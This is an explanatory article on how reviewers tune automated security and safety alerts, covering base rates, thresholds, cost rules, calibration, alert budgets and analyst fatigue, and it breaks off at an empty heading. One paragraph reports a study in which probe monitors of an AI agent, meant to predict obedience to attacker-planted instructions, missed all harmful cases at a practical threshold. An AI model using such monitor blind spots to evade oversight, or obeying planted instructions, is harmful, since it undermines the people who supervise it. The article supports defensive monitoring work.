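# How human reviewers tune automated security and safety alerts

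## What is an anomaly alert, and why are most alerts false?

An anomaly alert is a notice that an automated system sends for review because an event looks suspicious or unsafe. Companies use these systems to monitor their computer networks, hospitals to monitor patients, and AI developers to monitor what their models do. The alert comes from an anomaly detector, a program that scores events by how far they depart from normal. When a score passes a set level, called the threshold, the event becomes an alert and joins a queue for a reviewer to judge. In security work the reviewers are analysts, and many work in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems and reviews its alerts.

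A verdict is the reviewer's recorded judgement of an alert. An organisation can feed verdicts back into the detector to reduce alerts about harmless activity and catch more of what it missed. In security work, false alerts usually far outnumber true ones. This is partly because of badly written rules, but even a very good detector can produce mostly false alerts when real threats are rare.

### From a login to a verdict

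Suppose an employee's account signs in from London at 9:00 and from Madrid at 9:40. Each sign-in adds a line to a log, with the account, the time, the network address and a location estimated from that address. Neither line is odd on its own, but a rule can compare them. One published example is *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, which the security-software company Elastic wrote for Microsoft's login service. Every 30 minutes, the rule searches the last 90 minutes of successful logins and divides the distance between an account's login locations by the time between the logins. London and Madrid are about 1,260 km apart, so this account seems to have travelled at about 1,900 km/h. The rule uses this speed as its score and raises an alert if the score reaches the threshold of 800 km/h and the two places are at least 500 km apart.

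Elastic's rule treats every employee alike. Other detectors learn what is normal for each person. Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* describes a travel detector that spends seven days learning a new user's habits before it raises alerts about them. An administrator can set its sensitivity. On low or medium the detector suppresses alerts from places where the user often logs in, and on high it lets them through. (In June 2025 Microsoft began replacing detectors of this family with ones that adapt without manual configuration.)

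When the London–Madrid alert reaches the queue, a reviewer starts with triage, the quick first review that decides which alerts deserve investigation. Elastic suggests comparing the browser and operating system in the two sessions, since an intruder's almost always differ from the employee's. The reviewer can also look up who owns each network, because employees seldom log in from rented servers, check whether somebody registered a new phone number or authenticator app right after the login, or ask the employee. Innocent explanations include a VPN that routes traffic through another city, a mobile carrier that connects to the internet in another country, or a company desktop that runs in a distant data centre.

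Suppose the alert was caused by the company's own VPN. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* advises the reviewer to dismiss the alert and then tag the VPN's address range so that the detector will recognise it. If the login had been an intruder's, the advice would be to suspend the account and reset the password. By tagging the range, the reviewer uses a judgement about one login to change which later logins reach the queue. The effect is limited, because the detector treats a trip as safe only if both ends of it count as safe, and on the high setting not even then.

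### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An event is either harmful or harmless, and it either raises an alert or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how many events have each outcome on a day with a million events, 20 of them harmful, and a detector that catches 90% of the harmful events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Raises an alert | Raises no alert |
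|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | True positive: 18 | Missed detection: 2 |
| Harmless event | False positive: about 1,000 | True negative: about 998,980 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful events that raise an alert, 18 out of 20. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert, about 1,000 out of 999,980. Each of these rates uses the numbers in one row of the table. Precision, which uses the left-hand column, is the share of alerts that are about harmful events, 18 out of 1,018. The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful, here 20 in a million.

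The two missed detections in the table are events that raised no alert. A reviewer can also miss a threat by dismissing its alert or never reading it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool caught the malware, which counts as a successful detection by the measures above. A team in Bangalore passed the alert on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

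### The base-rate calculation

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alerts across 999,980 harmless events. There are only 18 true alerts, so precision is 1.8%, which means a reviewer will find something harmful in about one of every 57 alerts.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduced this argument to the field. The fallacy is judging a test by how often it is right while forgetting how rare the condition is. In the paper's medical example, a test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people so outnumber sick people that they produce about a hundred times as many positive results.

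Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then Bayes' theorem gives:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Half the alerts are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, that is, when f = b × d / (1 − b). With b at 0.00002 and d at 0.9, f is about 0.0018%, or one false alert for every 55,000 or so harmless events. The detector in the table would have to cut its false positives about 55-fold to reach that rate. Catching all 20 harmful events would raise its precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it, to 3.5%.

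Axelsson pictured a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day, and two intrusions that touch ten records each, which gives the figure of 20 in a million. On those assumptions, a detector with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 and a detection rate of 70% reaches a precision of 58%. Even with perfect detection, it reaches only about 66%. He then compared the published detectors of the day with that standard. The anomaly detectors all had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors, which look for known attacks using descriptions written in advance, came close, though their tests partly used simulated traffic. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was his own guess, as figures for real intrusions were hard to find. The same arithmetic applies to any base rate, but the resulting precision varies a good deal. At 200 harmful events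 in a million, the detector in the table would have a precision of about 15%.

The number of false alerts also depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson grouped his records in tens, which leaves the base rate unchanged but cuts the number of false alerts tenfold. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) instead counts single network packets. On a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, a typical figure in the research Erbacher reviewed, would produce about 443,000 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, every shift would need about 37,000 analysts. Erbacher grants that the problem is milder when whole connections are counted, but his calculation shows why a false alert rate that looks acceptable in a paper can make a detector useless on a live network.

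For the same reason, Erbacher rejects accuracy, the share of all events classified correctly, as a measure of a detector. The detector in the table is 99.9% accurate, but one that never raised an alert would be 99.998% accurate.

The phrase "false alarm rate" has several meanings in this literature, so it is safest to check the denominator. Axelsson defines it as the false-positive rate. Other authors mean the share of alerts that are false, as Axelsson also does once when writing of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms. The detector in the table has a false alarm rate of 0.1% by the first definition and 98.2% by the second. Erbacher found papers that use the phrase for the share of attacks missed, and one that uses "detection rate" for precision. He also found a review that compared such figures from different papers as if they measured the same thing. The confusion persists in recent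 work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-positive rate over alerts already raised, as the share of benign alerts that an analyst wrongly labels malicious.

### What one operations centre recorded

Security teams rarely publish their alert logs. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose operations centre has nine members. The centre's monitoring tool raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 24,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. These figures are averages for two separate periods, though people sometimes quote them as a daily range. The earlier period included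 a huge wave of scanning by a botnet. By the later period, the centre had better-tuned rules and a router that blocked some attackers automatically.

The router handled 45% of the later alerts, leaving nearly 14,000 a day for people to review. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, nine analysts working eight hours each could examine fewer than 900. The queue was about 16 times their review capacity, the number of alerts they can examine properly in a given time.

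For the later period, Yang and colleagues worked out with the centre's analysts what had set the alerts off.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack: the attacker got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger: the rule matched correctly, but the activity was legitimate | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

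The 0.01% rests on three attacks, and one of them produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. In November 2021 an intruder entered a database server through a username that had no password, which raised no alert. Two minutes later the server began scanning other machines and trying passwords, and this set off many alerts until an analyst disconnected it about three and a half hours after the break-in. The same attacker had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, but raised only five alerts, too few to stand out. Without this attacker the share of true attacks would be about one alert in a million, and with another like it the share would double to about 0.02%. Alerts about successful attacks are therefore very rare, but 0.01% is not a precise estimate of their share.

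Ndichu and colleagues read the figure as a real-world example of Axelsson's skew. They seem right about the rarity, but 0.01% and 1.8% do not measure the same thing. Axelsson counted attempted intrusions as harmful, while Yang and colleagues call only successful ones "true attacks". If failed attempts count as harmful, at least 27% of the centre's alerts were about something harmful, even if most of it was routine scanning that needed no human response. The log also can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because it contains only alerts and no count of the harmless events that didn't trigger one.

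Yang and colleagues also found that, despite the large number of alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks over the four years had no related alert. The owners of the stolen accounts noticed two of these attacks, and other people or tools found the other two. These figures cover only network alerts and come from one research centre with an unusually open network. A bank's figures would probably differ.

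### False alarms and benign triggers

Almost half of the alerts in that table came from rules that worked as intended. The term "benign trigger" comes from a practitioner whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed. They surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and then interviewed 21 from seven centres, mostly in Britain. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. One respondent estimated that one in 100 alerts is genuine, and another estimated 50 in 200.

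The figure in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the alerts covered by such estimates are not errors by the tool. They separate false alarms, where no security-related event took place, from benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched activity that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. One interviewee gave the example of a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, which is always right but produces many alerts because many companies run a lot of outdated Java. Interviews from seven centres cannot establish how common benign triggers are, but the 49% that Yang and colleagues counted, flagging only clear cases, supports the same conclusion.

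About 2.7 million of the 7 million benign triggers came from outside firms the centre had hired to test its defences. Another 2.6 million were mostly notices that the monitoring tool's own logging had failed, which have little to do with attacks. Some 1.4 million arose because the centre's machines hosted partner organisations' websites, which can also be a sign that an intruder has taken over a machine.

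The two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. Alahmadi and colleagues heard about a furniture seller whose customers buy a "drop table". Those words are also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off the rule for database attacks. The text matched the rule, but nothing resembling an attack happened. Microsoft's investigation guide is also inconsistent about authorised actions by administrators. It labels the mass deletion of cloud storage a false positive, but the creation of many virtual machines a "benign true positive". Any published share of false alerts depends on how such cases are labelled.

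False alarms and benign triggers need different fixes. A false alarm calls for a better rule, such as one that looks for the structure of a database attack instead of two words. *Ruling the Unruly*, a 2025 paper on designing low-noise detection rules, cites research that attributes a great deal of needless work to unspecific rules. It also reports the criticism that software which sorts alerts afterwards is an "end of pipe" solution. With a benign trigger, the rule may be sound, and rewriting it could cause the organisation to miss a real attack. The usual fix is an exclusion, a condition that stops the rule from raising an alert in a stated circumstance, such as a scan from a testing firm's address during the week of its test. Analysts can add exclusions in Microsoft's Sentinel monitoring product, where they expire after 24 hours by default.

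Some products have separate verdicts for false alerts and for correct alerts about harmless activity. In Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a reviewer can confirm that a login was safe, which trains the system not to count similar logins as risky in future. The reviewer can instead dismiss the risk as real but not malicious, and similar logins then remain under evaluation. A reviewer who marks an authorised break-in test as safe in effect trains the detector to treat break-ins of that type as normal.

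Exclusions have to be narrow for the same reason. Elastic advises customers whose staff work on cloud desktops to exempt only the network those desktops use, and warns against exempting cloud networks in general because attackers rent servers there too. Raising the threshold is no substitute for exclusions. The interviewee who supplied the term "benign trigger" said that one "manifests in the same way as particular malware would", so it can score as high as an attack. A threshold high enough to suppress alerts from benign triggers may therefore suppress alerts from attacks too.

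## Where should the alert threshold be set?

Lowering the threshold flags more harmful events but also more harmless ones. The right balance depends on how much effort a review takes, how much harm a missed threat does and how many alerts the reviewers can get through. When there are more alerts than they can review, the most sensitive setting can end up catching the fewest threats.

### The threshold curve

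A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The table below shows three points on an invented curve, for a day with a million events, 20 of them harmful. The middle row is the detector from the base-rate calculation.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
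| Loose | 95% | 0.2% | 19 | 2,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.01% | 14 | 100 |

Moving the threshold from strict to middle adds four detections and 900 false alerts, while moving it from middle to loose adds one more detection and another 1,000 false alerts. Each further detection brings more false alerts because the remaining harmful events look more and more like ordinary activity.

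Moving the threshold only chooses a point on this curve. Improving the detector changes the curve, giving a higher detection rate at the same false-positive rate. A well-made exclusion does this by removing false alerts without losing detections. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured another improvement by comparing two versions of a detector in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Both used the same signals, but one also passed suspicion along the links between a person, their devices and their accounts. When each was allowed ten false positives a day, the linked version found 81% of the attacks that crossed several systems and the other found 62%. The weaker version could only have closed that gap by raising more false alerts.

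People often summarize a curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a random harmful event scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect detector gets 1 and a coin flip gets 0.5. But the area averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read an AI agent's internal activity to predict whether it would obey instructions an attacker had planted. One monitor had an area of 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases.

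### The cost rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general principle for choosing between actions when mistakes have unequal costs: estimate the probabilities, then take the action with the lowest expected cost. For alerts the derivation is short. Let p be the probability that an event is harmful, c the cost of a review, and L the loss that catching a harmful event averts. Leaving the event alone has an expected cost of p × L. Reviewing it costs c, whatever the reviewer finds. So a review pays when p × L is greater than c, or:

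alert when p > c / L

A common textbook formula sets the alert threshold at the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a miss. Let c be the cost of a review, which is also the cost of a false positive, and L the loss from a missed event. The formula gives a threshold of c/L if the cost of a miss is taken as L − c, because catching the event would also have required a review.

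Suppose a review costs $5 and a catch averts $2,500 in losses. Reviewing a group of alerts is then worthwhile if more than one in 500 is true. The middle setting adds 904 alerts to the strict one, and four of them are true, or one in 226, so they are worth reviewing. The loose setting adds another 1,001 alerts with only one true alert among them, which is below the cut-off, so the middle setting is the best of the three. The precision of the whole queue can't be used to make this choice. About one in 106 of all the loose setting's alerts is true, but that average includes the alerts from the stricter settings, which are true far more often than the last 1,001.

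The loss is usually the hardest number to find. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, count the damage an intruder does while undetected and the cost of restoring the system. They weigh these against the responder's time and any slowdown for users during the investigation. They suggest using industry surveys for a rough range and an organisation's own records for the estimate. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends asking domain experts for plausible bounds. Bounds may well be enough, since any loss between about $1,100 and $5,000 in the example leads to the middle setting.

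The best threshold also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of network sessions that are intrusions. Ulvila and Gaffney analysed a test, run for the US defence research agency DARPA in 1998, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. They assumed that a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The best setting for one detector caught 72% of intrusions and flagged 0.015% of harmless sessions. If only one or two sessions in a million had been intrusions, the best setting would have raised fewer alerts, catching 66% of intrusions and flagging 0.005% of harmless sessions.

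### Calibrated scores

The cost rule compares a probability with c / L, but many detector scores are not probabilities. The score in the impossible-travel rule, for example, is a speed. Even a score between 0 and 1 may only rank events. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the events scored at 1% turn out to be harmful. Brom (2026) points out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of decisions and guarantees nothing about any one of them.

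To check calibration, a team can sort events with known outcomes into bins by score, then compare the average score in each bin with the share of its events that were harmful. The average of these gaps, weighted by bin size, is the expected calibration error. Brom uses 15 equal bins and warns that the result depends on the binning and is too high when bins hold few events.

Equal-width bins are close to useless for rare threats. With 15 bins, the lowest covers 0 to 6.7%, so cut-offs of one in 500 and one in 2,000 both fall inside it, and the check could miss a detector that confuses the two. The bins around the cut-off need to be narrow, and filling them takes a lot of data. If one event in 500 is harmful, a bin needs about 5,000 events with known outcomes to contain ten harmful ones.

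The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each event's score and its outcome, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A lower Brier score is better. Rare threats distort it just as they distort accuracy. In the example, giving every event a score of 0 would produce a near-perfect Brier score of 0.00002. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving the true alerts as a group the same weight as the false ones.

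A detector can rank events well and still be badly calibrated. One of Canale's scoring methods found about half the attacks while raising no more than ten false positives a day, but its Brier score was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by scoring every event 0.5. The usual repair is to fit a function that converts the scores into observed frequencies. The result needs checking near the threshold in particular, because Brom found that a standard correction, which rescales all the scores with a single number, failed at the extreme end of the range. The threshold falls there when one kind of error costs far more than the other. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a team with calibrated scores knows how to move the threshold if the costs or the base rate change.

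### When reviewers cannot read every alert

So far we have assumed that someone reviews every alert. Now suppose the team can review at most 150 a day, which would take about twelve and a half hours of work at Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour. That is a plausible size for a real queue. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and close to 1,000 in the largest environments, though it notes that other reports give far higher figures.

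If the reviewers pick alerts at random and never make a mistake, the number of harmful events they catch is the number of true alerts multiplied by the share of the queue they read.

- Loose: 19 × 150 / 2,019, or about 1.4
- Middle: 18 × 150 / 1,018, or about 2.7
- Strict: all 14, because the queue has only 114 alerts

The detector with the highest detection rate now leads to the fewest catches, by a factor of ten. The detector itself is unchanged, but it raises so many extra alerts that reviewers don't get to most of the true ones.

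Random picking is a pessimistic assumption, and ranking the queue by score removes most of the penalty. All three settings use the same scores, so the top 114 alerts in the loose queue are the ones the strict setting would have raised. Reviewers who start from the top catch the same 14 harmful events and have time for 36 more alerts, which add about 0.16 catches on average. With a perfectly ranked queue, reviewers catch about 14.2 harmful events under both the loose and middle settings, slightly more than under the strict one.

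Uetz and colleagues ranked the alerts in eight datasets by a score that combined the severity level of the rule that fired with simple statistics, such as how many different rules had fired on the same machine within an hour. The dataset with the smallest share of true alerts had 44 among 9,186. A team that read only the top 10% of the alerts would have found 43 of them. Sorting by severity level alone would have found about 29, and picking at random would have found four or five. Most of the data came from test networks, and the attack in the one company network was simulated, so the margin may be smaller in practice.

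Those results also relied on alerts that arrived after the one being scored. When Uetz and colleagues let the score use only earlier alerts, the average area under the curve fell from 0.92 to 0.75. Any live queue has this problem because reviewers don't know which alerts will arrive later. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) describes a replay of recorded computer activity in which a rolling cap of ten alerts discarded both true alerts because earlier ones had already filled the queue. Four of the five models that voted on the true alerts had agreed. Both alerts came from a single episode, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

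Alerts can also expire before anyone reviews them. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud review for Brazil's instant-payment system, in which a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night before it goes through. With three analysts instead of the full team of six, 77% of the alerts from a fixed threshold expired, compared with 12% under a rule that raised its threshold as the queue grew. The fixed rule was clearly better with the full team, partly because it also blocked the highest-scoring payments without review, but with half the team, fraud losses were about the same under both rules. When the full team's hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired, compared with 2% when staffing followed the pattern of arrivals. A daily capacity of 150 is therefore only an approximation, because no alerts are reviewed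 in hours when no reviewer is on duty.

### Costs, false-positive rates and alert budgets

An organisation can choose its threshold by minimising expected cost, by capping the false-positive rate or by capping the number of alerts per day.

Minimising losses is the only one of these policies that takes account of what is at stake. It needs calibrated scores and an estimate of the loss, and it can produce more alerts than the team can review. In the example, a cut-off of one in 500 would require 1,018 reviews a day from a team that can do 150.

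A team can cap the false-positive rate by setting the threshold on a sample of harmless events, without estimating how harmful each type of error is or calibrating the detector's scores. A cap is useful for comparing detectors but controls workload poorly, because the number of false alerts grows with traffic. The rate also depends on the unit it is measured over. Gao calculates that if a harmless task gives a monitor ten independent chances to raise an alarm, a 5% false-positive rate per chance becomes about 40% per task.

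A cap on alerts per day, or alert budget, directly limits the reviewers' workload. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for monitoring intensive-care patients, recommends that the clinical team agree on the budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, which makes 120 scores. If the staff will accept two alerts a day, the system can flag at most 1.7% of them. The proposal adds the condition that at least one alert in three should call for action, because even a short queue can be full of alerts that don't. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* similarly compares its models for end-of-life care alerts at a setting where each would produce about six alerts a day. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that research on ranking security alerts measure performance on a queue as long as the analysts' daily caseload.

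An alert budget keeps the queue the same size even when detection gets worse, so someone watching only the queue's size won't notice the decline. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, one detector limited to ten false positives a day went from finding 62% of attacks to finding 32%.

For most teams, an alert budget seems the sensible starting point, and they can use the cost rule to check whether the budget is large enough. In the ranked example, the 150th alert has about a one in 226 chance of being true, while the cost rule would justify reviewing alerts with a chance as low as one in 500. Having an analyst review another 96 alerts a day would cost $480 a day at $5 a review and catch about 0.42 more harmful events a day, worth about $1,060. The organisation should therefore hire before it tightens the threshold.

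### Would it be safer to flag everything?

If a miss is costly enough, c / L approaches zero and the cost rule seems to justify an alert for every event. Compared with the loose setting, flagging everything would add about 998,000 reviews a day, at a cost of about $5 million, and find one more harmful event. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. If that last event would otherwise have become an average breach, flagging everything would nearly break even on cost alone.

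Missing one harmful event probably won't lead to a breach. Many such events are failed attempts, and one intrusion usually leaves several traces, so missing one event seldom means missing the whole attack. The formula for setting the threshold should therefore use the loss averted by catching that one event, which is much smaller than the cost of a breach.

The larger problem is capacity, because reviewing a million events a day would take more than 10,000 analysts. If the team still reviewed 150 a day and picked them at random, it would catch about one harmful event a year. If it ranked the events, it would read the same 150 as before, and the other 999,850 alerts would go unread. High stakes are a reason to hire more reviewers or build a better detector.

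Treating everything as a threat can be right when threats are common and responding costs little. In Ulvila and Gaffney's example, where a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, treating every session as an intrusion is the best policy when intrusions make up more than about one in 140 sessions.

### Thresholds that overshoot their budget

A team has to choose its threshold using past data, which may not match future data. Canale's study, dated 26 November 2026, tested this in ten simulated worlds, each a separate run of the same company. Using the first three worlds, Canale set each detector's threshold at the lowest score that kept false positives to at most ten a day, then applied it unchanged to the other seven. In the table, a signal is a single suspicious observation, and a fusion method combines several signals into one risk score.

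| Detector | Attacks found | False positives a day (average) | Worlds above ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned rules | 43% | 0.4 | 0 of 7 |
| Fusion that discounts signals from rules that fire often | 44% | 8.7 | 2 of 7 |
| The same, using tuned rules | 61% | 9.4 | 4 of 7 |
| Fusion across linked accounts and devices, using tuned rules | 71% | 10.9 | 3 of 7 |
| Detection stage of the recommended system | 71% | 11.0 | 4 of 7 |

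The fusion methods that used tuned rules found almost the same share of attacks as they did with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The average overshoot was also small, at most one false positive a day. But false positives exceeded the limit in up to four of the seven worlds, so it was more a target than a limit. The tuned rules stayed far below the limit, but only because they gave most alerts the same score, which meant the threshold had to keep or drop large groups of alerts together.

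These worlds came from one simulator with the same settings, so they differed only by chance. Real data also have drift, a change over time in normal or harmful activity that makes an old setting less accurate. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of real samples and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files. Over the next eleven months, the area under its curve never fell below 0.9986, yet the false-positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. On a million harmless files, 0.62% would mean 6,200 false alerts instead of the planned 1,000. Canale advises monitoring how many alerts the threshold produces, because the area under the curve can stay high while the false-positive rate rises.

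Thresholds in other fields can also miss their target false alarm rates. In Gao's tests, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20%. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) set thresholds for financial warnings to give 0.5, 1 and 2 false alerts per security per year and got 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64, so the actual rate can be above or below the target.

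Part of the overshoot comes from choosing a threshold that only just meets its target on the sample, which leaves no room for an unlucky sample. Brom studied models that answer automatically when their confidence passes a threshold, with a target accuracy for those answers. Thresholds that just met the target on the sample missed it in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that required a statistical safety margin met it in all 190. A margin doesn't protect against changes in the data, though, and on newly collected items even the methods with one missed the target in two of six cases.

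The margin also needs a large sample. Suppose a team takes m independent harmless events and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The chance that more than a share f of future harmless events will score above it is at most (1 − f)^m. Gao calculates that the team needs 59 harmless events to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of future ones will score above the threshold. By the same formula, the strict setting's 0.01% limit would take about 30,000 events at the same confidence. One of Gao's test sets had only 23 harmless events, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

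### Different thresholds for different assets

The cost rule also implies that different systems should have different thresholds. If a break-in at the server that controls every employee's login would do 100 times as much damage as one on a test laptop, the server's threshold should be 100 times lower. Reviewers who share one queue can do the equivalent by ranking alerts by p × L, which puts an alert with a 1% chance of averting a $1 million loss ahead of one with a 20% chance of averting a $5,000 loss.

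Uetz and colleagues describe products that already do something like this, raising an alert's score when it concerns an important machine or user. They left these adjustments out of their tests because the values are largely subjective, so there is little evidence for any particular set of weights. They did test the severity levels that rule authors assign. On three of the eight data sets, these ranked alerts no better than chance, or barely better. Severity describes how bad an attack would be if it were real, and is a poor substitute for the probability that it is real.

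Severe and rare alerts can also go straight to analysts. In Canale's recommended system, sending alerts for events such as a program breaking out of its isolated container directly to analysts raised the share of attacks found by up to 1.9 percentage points.

Every additional threshold needs its own data, however. An organisation can meet a 5% cap overall while one department has a much higher rate. Gao notes that guaranteeing the cap for each group requires enough harmless cases from each, and several groups in Gao's tests had too few. Most teams can probably support only a handful of thresholds, for the assets where the losses differ most.

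## What do many false alerts do to the people who review them?

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who reads an alert judges it correctly. That becomes doubtful when people read alerts all day and nearly all are false. "Alert fatigue" is the usual term for the resulting decline in attention, trust or accuracy, but it covers at least four effects with different causes.

Many false alerts can overload reviewers. When alerts arrive faster than people can examine them, some get a hurried look or none. Reviewers can also lose trust in the alerts, having seen so many false ones that they expect the next to be false too. Vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention, declines over a long watch. People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they are rested and have plenty of time. Hiring more reviewers would relieve overload, but it wouldn't make true alerts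 more common.

Sawyer (2015) found signs that overload and rare targets affect performance separately. In simulated driving, cyberattack and battlefield tasks, having more to do at once tended to slow people's responses, while rarer targets lowered their accuracy.

### An experiment with no time limit

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested whether people judge alerts less well when more of them are false. They recruited 52 volunteers at a North Carolina university, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists, and discarded the data of one who answered a check question wrong. The volunteers played junior analysts deciding which impossible-travel alerts to escalate to a senior colleague. Each alert gave the two cities, the successful and failed logins from each, the type of internet provider, the time between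 logins and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN. A playbook listed typical travel times and explained how to weigh the other clues.

Each participant judged 50 alerts. In one group, 25 of the alerts (50%) were false, and in the other, 43 (86%) were. Participants were not told how reliable the detector was or whether their verdicts were right.

| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
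|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alerts escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations, median | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| All alerts judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |

The second group took about 40% longer. The differences in time and precision were statistically significant, but the difference in the share of true alerts escalated was not (p = 0.098).

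The drop in precision is mostly another effect of the base rate, rather than a sign of worse judgement. Based on the group averages, participants escalated about 28% of the false alerts in the 50% group and about 23% in the 86% group. If people in the 50% group had kept the same habits but faced seven true alerts and 43 false ones, they would have escalated about 5.5 true alerts and 12 false ones, for a precision of 0.31. So the extra false alerts didn't make participants worse at recognising a false alert, but they still caused a real problem by filling the senior analyst's queue with mostly false cases.

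The extra time is harder to explain. The 86% group spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alert, and the 50% group spent 15.6. Slower checks of false alerts could account for the whole gap only if they took about three times as long as checks of true ones. Layman and Roden suggest that the 86% group saw too few true alerts to learn what one looks like. They cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), which trained people on sets of alerts that were 52% or 12% true and then tested everyone on a set that was 32% true. The people who had trained on more true alerts caught more of them in the test and raised fewer false alarms.

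The reviewers showed little sign of fatigue in the ordinary sense. The two groups were equally confident in their verdicts, and their ratings of effort and frustration did not differ significantly.

The nonsignificant result for missed threats is very uncertain. The 86% group had only seven true alerts, so each one a participant missed lowered their score by 14 percentage points. Given the spread of the scores, the data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a loss of about 20 points. *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability* (Cooke, 2019) also found no difference when 172 psychology students worked with simulated detectors that were 60%, 80% or 95% reliable.

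### Finding attacks among irrelevant alerts

Layman and Roden asked for a verdict on every alert. In a working operations centre, analysts choose what to open, and they can miss an attack because they never get to its alert. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, ran an experiment closer to that situation. They put 124 master's students, in 63 small teams, in front of a Dutch university's real monitoring system and played recorded network traffic with two attacks added. (Centres can also use planted attacks like these to measure what they miss.)

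Half the teams used the monitoring software's default rules. For the others, Rosso and colleagues switched off 2,753 of the 19,731 active rules, or 14%. The disabled rules reported activity the university allows, such as the use of chat programs and the anonymity network Tor. Neither attack triggered any of these rules, so both groups had the same alerts about the attacks.

| Attack reported | Default rules (32 teams) | Tuned rules (31 teams) |
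|---|---|---|
| Password guessing, which raised many high-priority alerts | 10 | 12 |
| Mail-server break-in, which raised one high-priority alert | 9 | 17 |
| Both | 1 | 7 |

Of the tuned teams, 55% reported the mail-server attack, compared with 28% of the other teams. Their odds of reporting it, meaning the number of teams that did divided by the number that didn't, were 3.04 times as high. The odds ratio for reporting both attacks was 8.49, but that figure is based on eight teams and could easily have come out much lower or higher. The difference for the password attack was not significant. The tuned teams found that attack less often than the mail-server one, even though it set off far more alerts.

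The students had 50 minutes. Rosso and colleagues think the teams with default rules either had too many alerts to get through or spent too long on each one, which would make this a case of overload. The teams with tuned rules also filed more reports about things other than the two attacks, 60 compared with 54. Students earned credit for finding an attack and faced no penalty for false reports, so some of the advantage of the teams with tuned rules may come from filing more reports. Once a team had found an attack, tuning made no significant difference to how well the team worked out what the attacker had done.

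### When true alerts are rare

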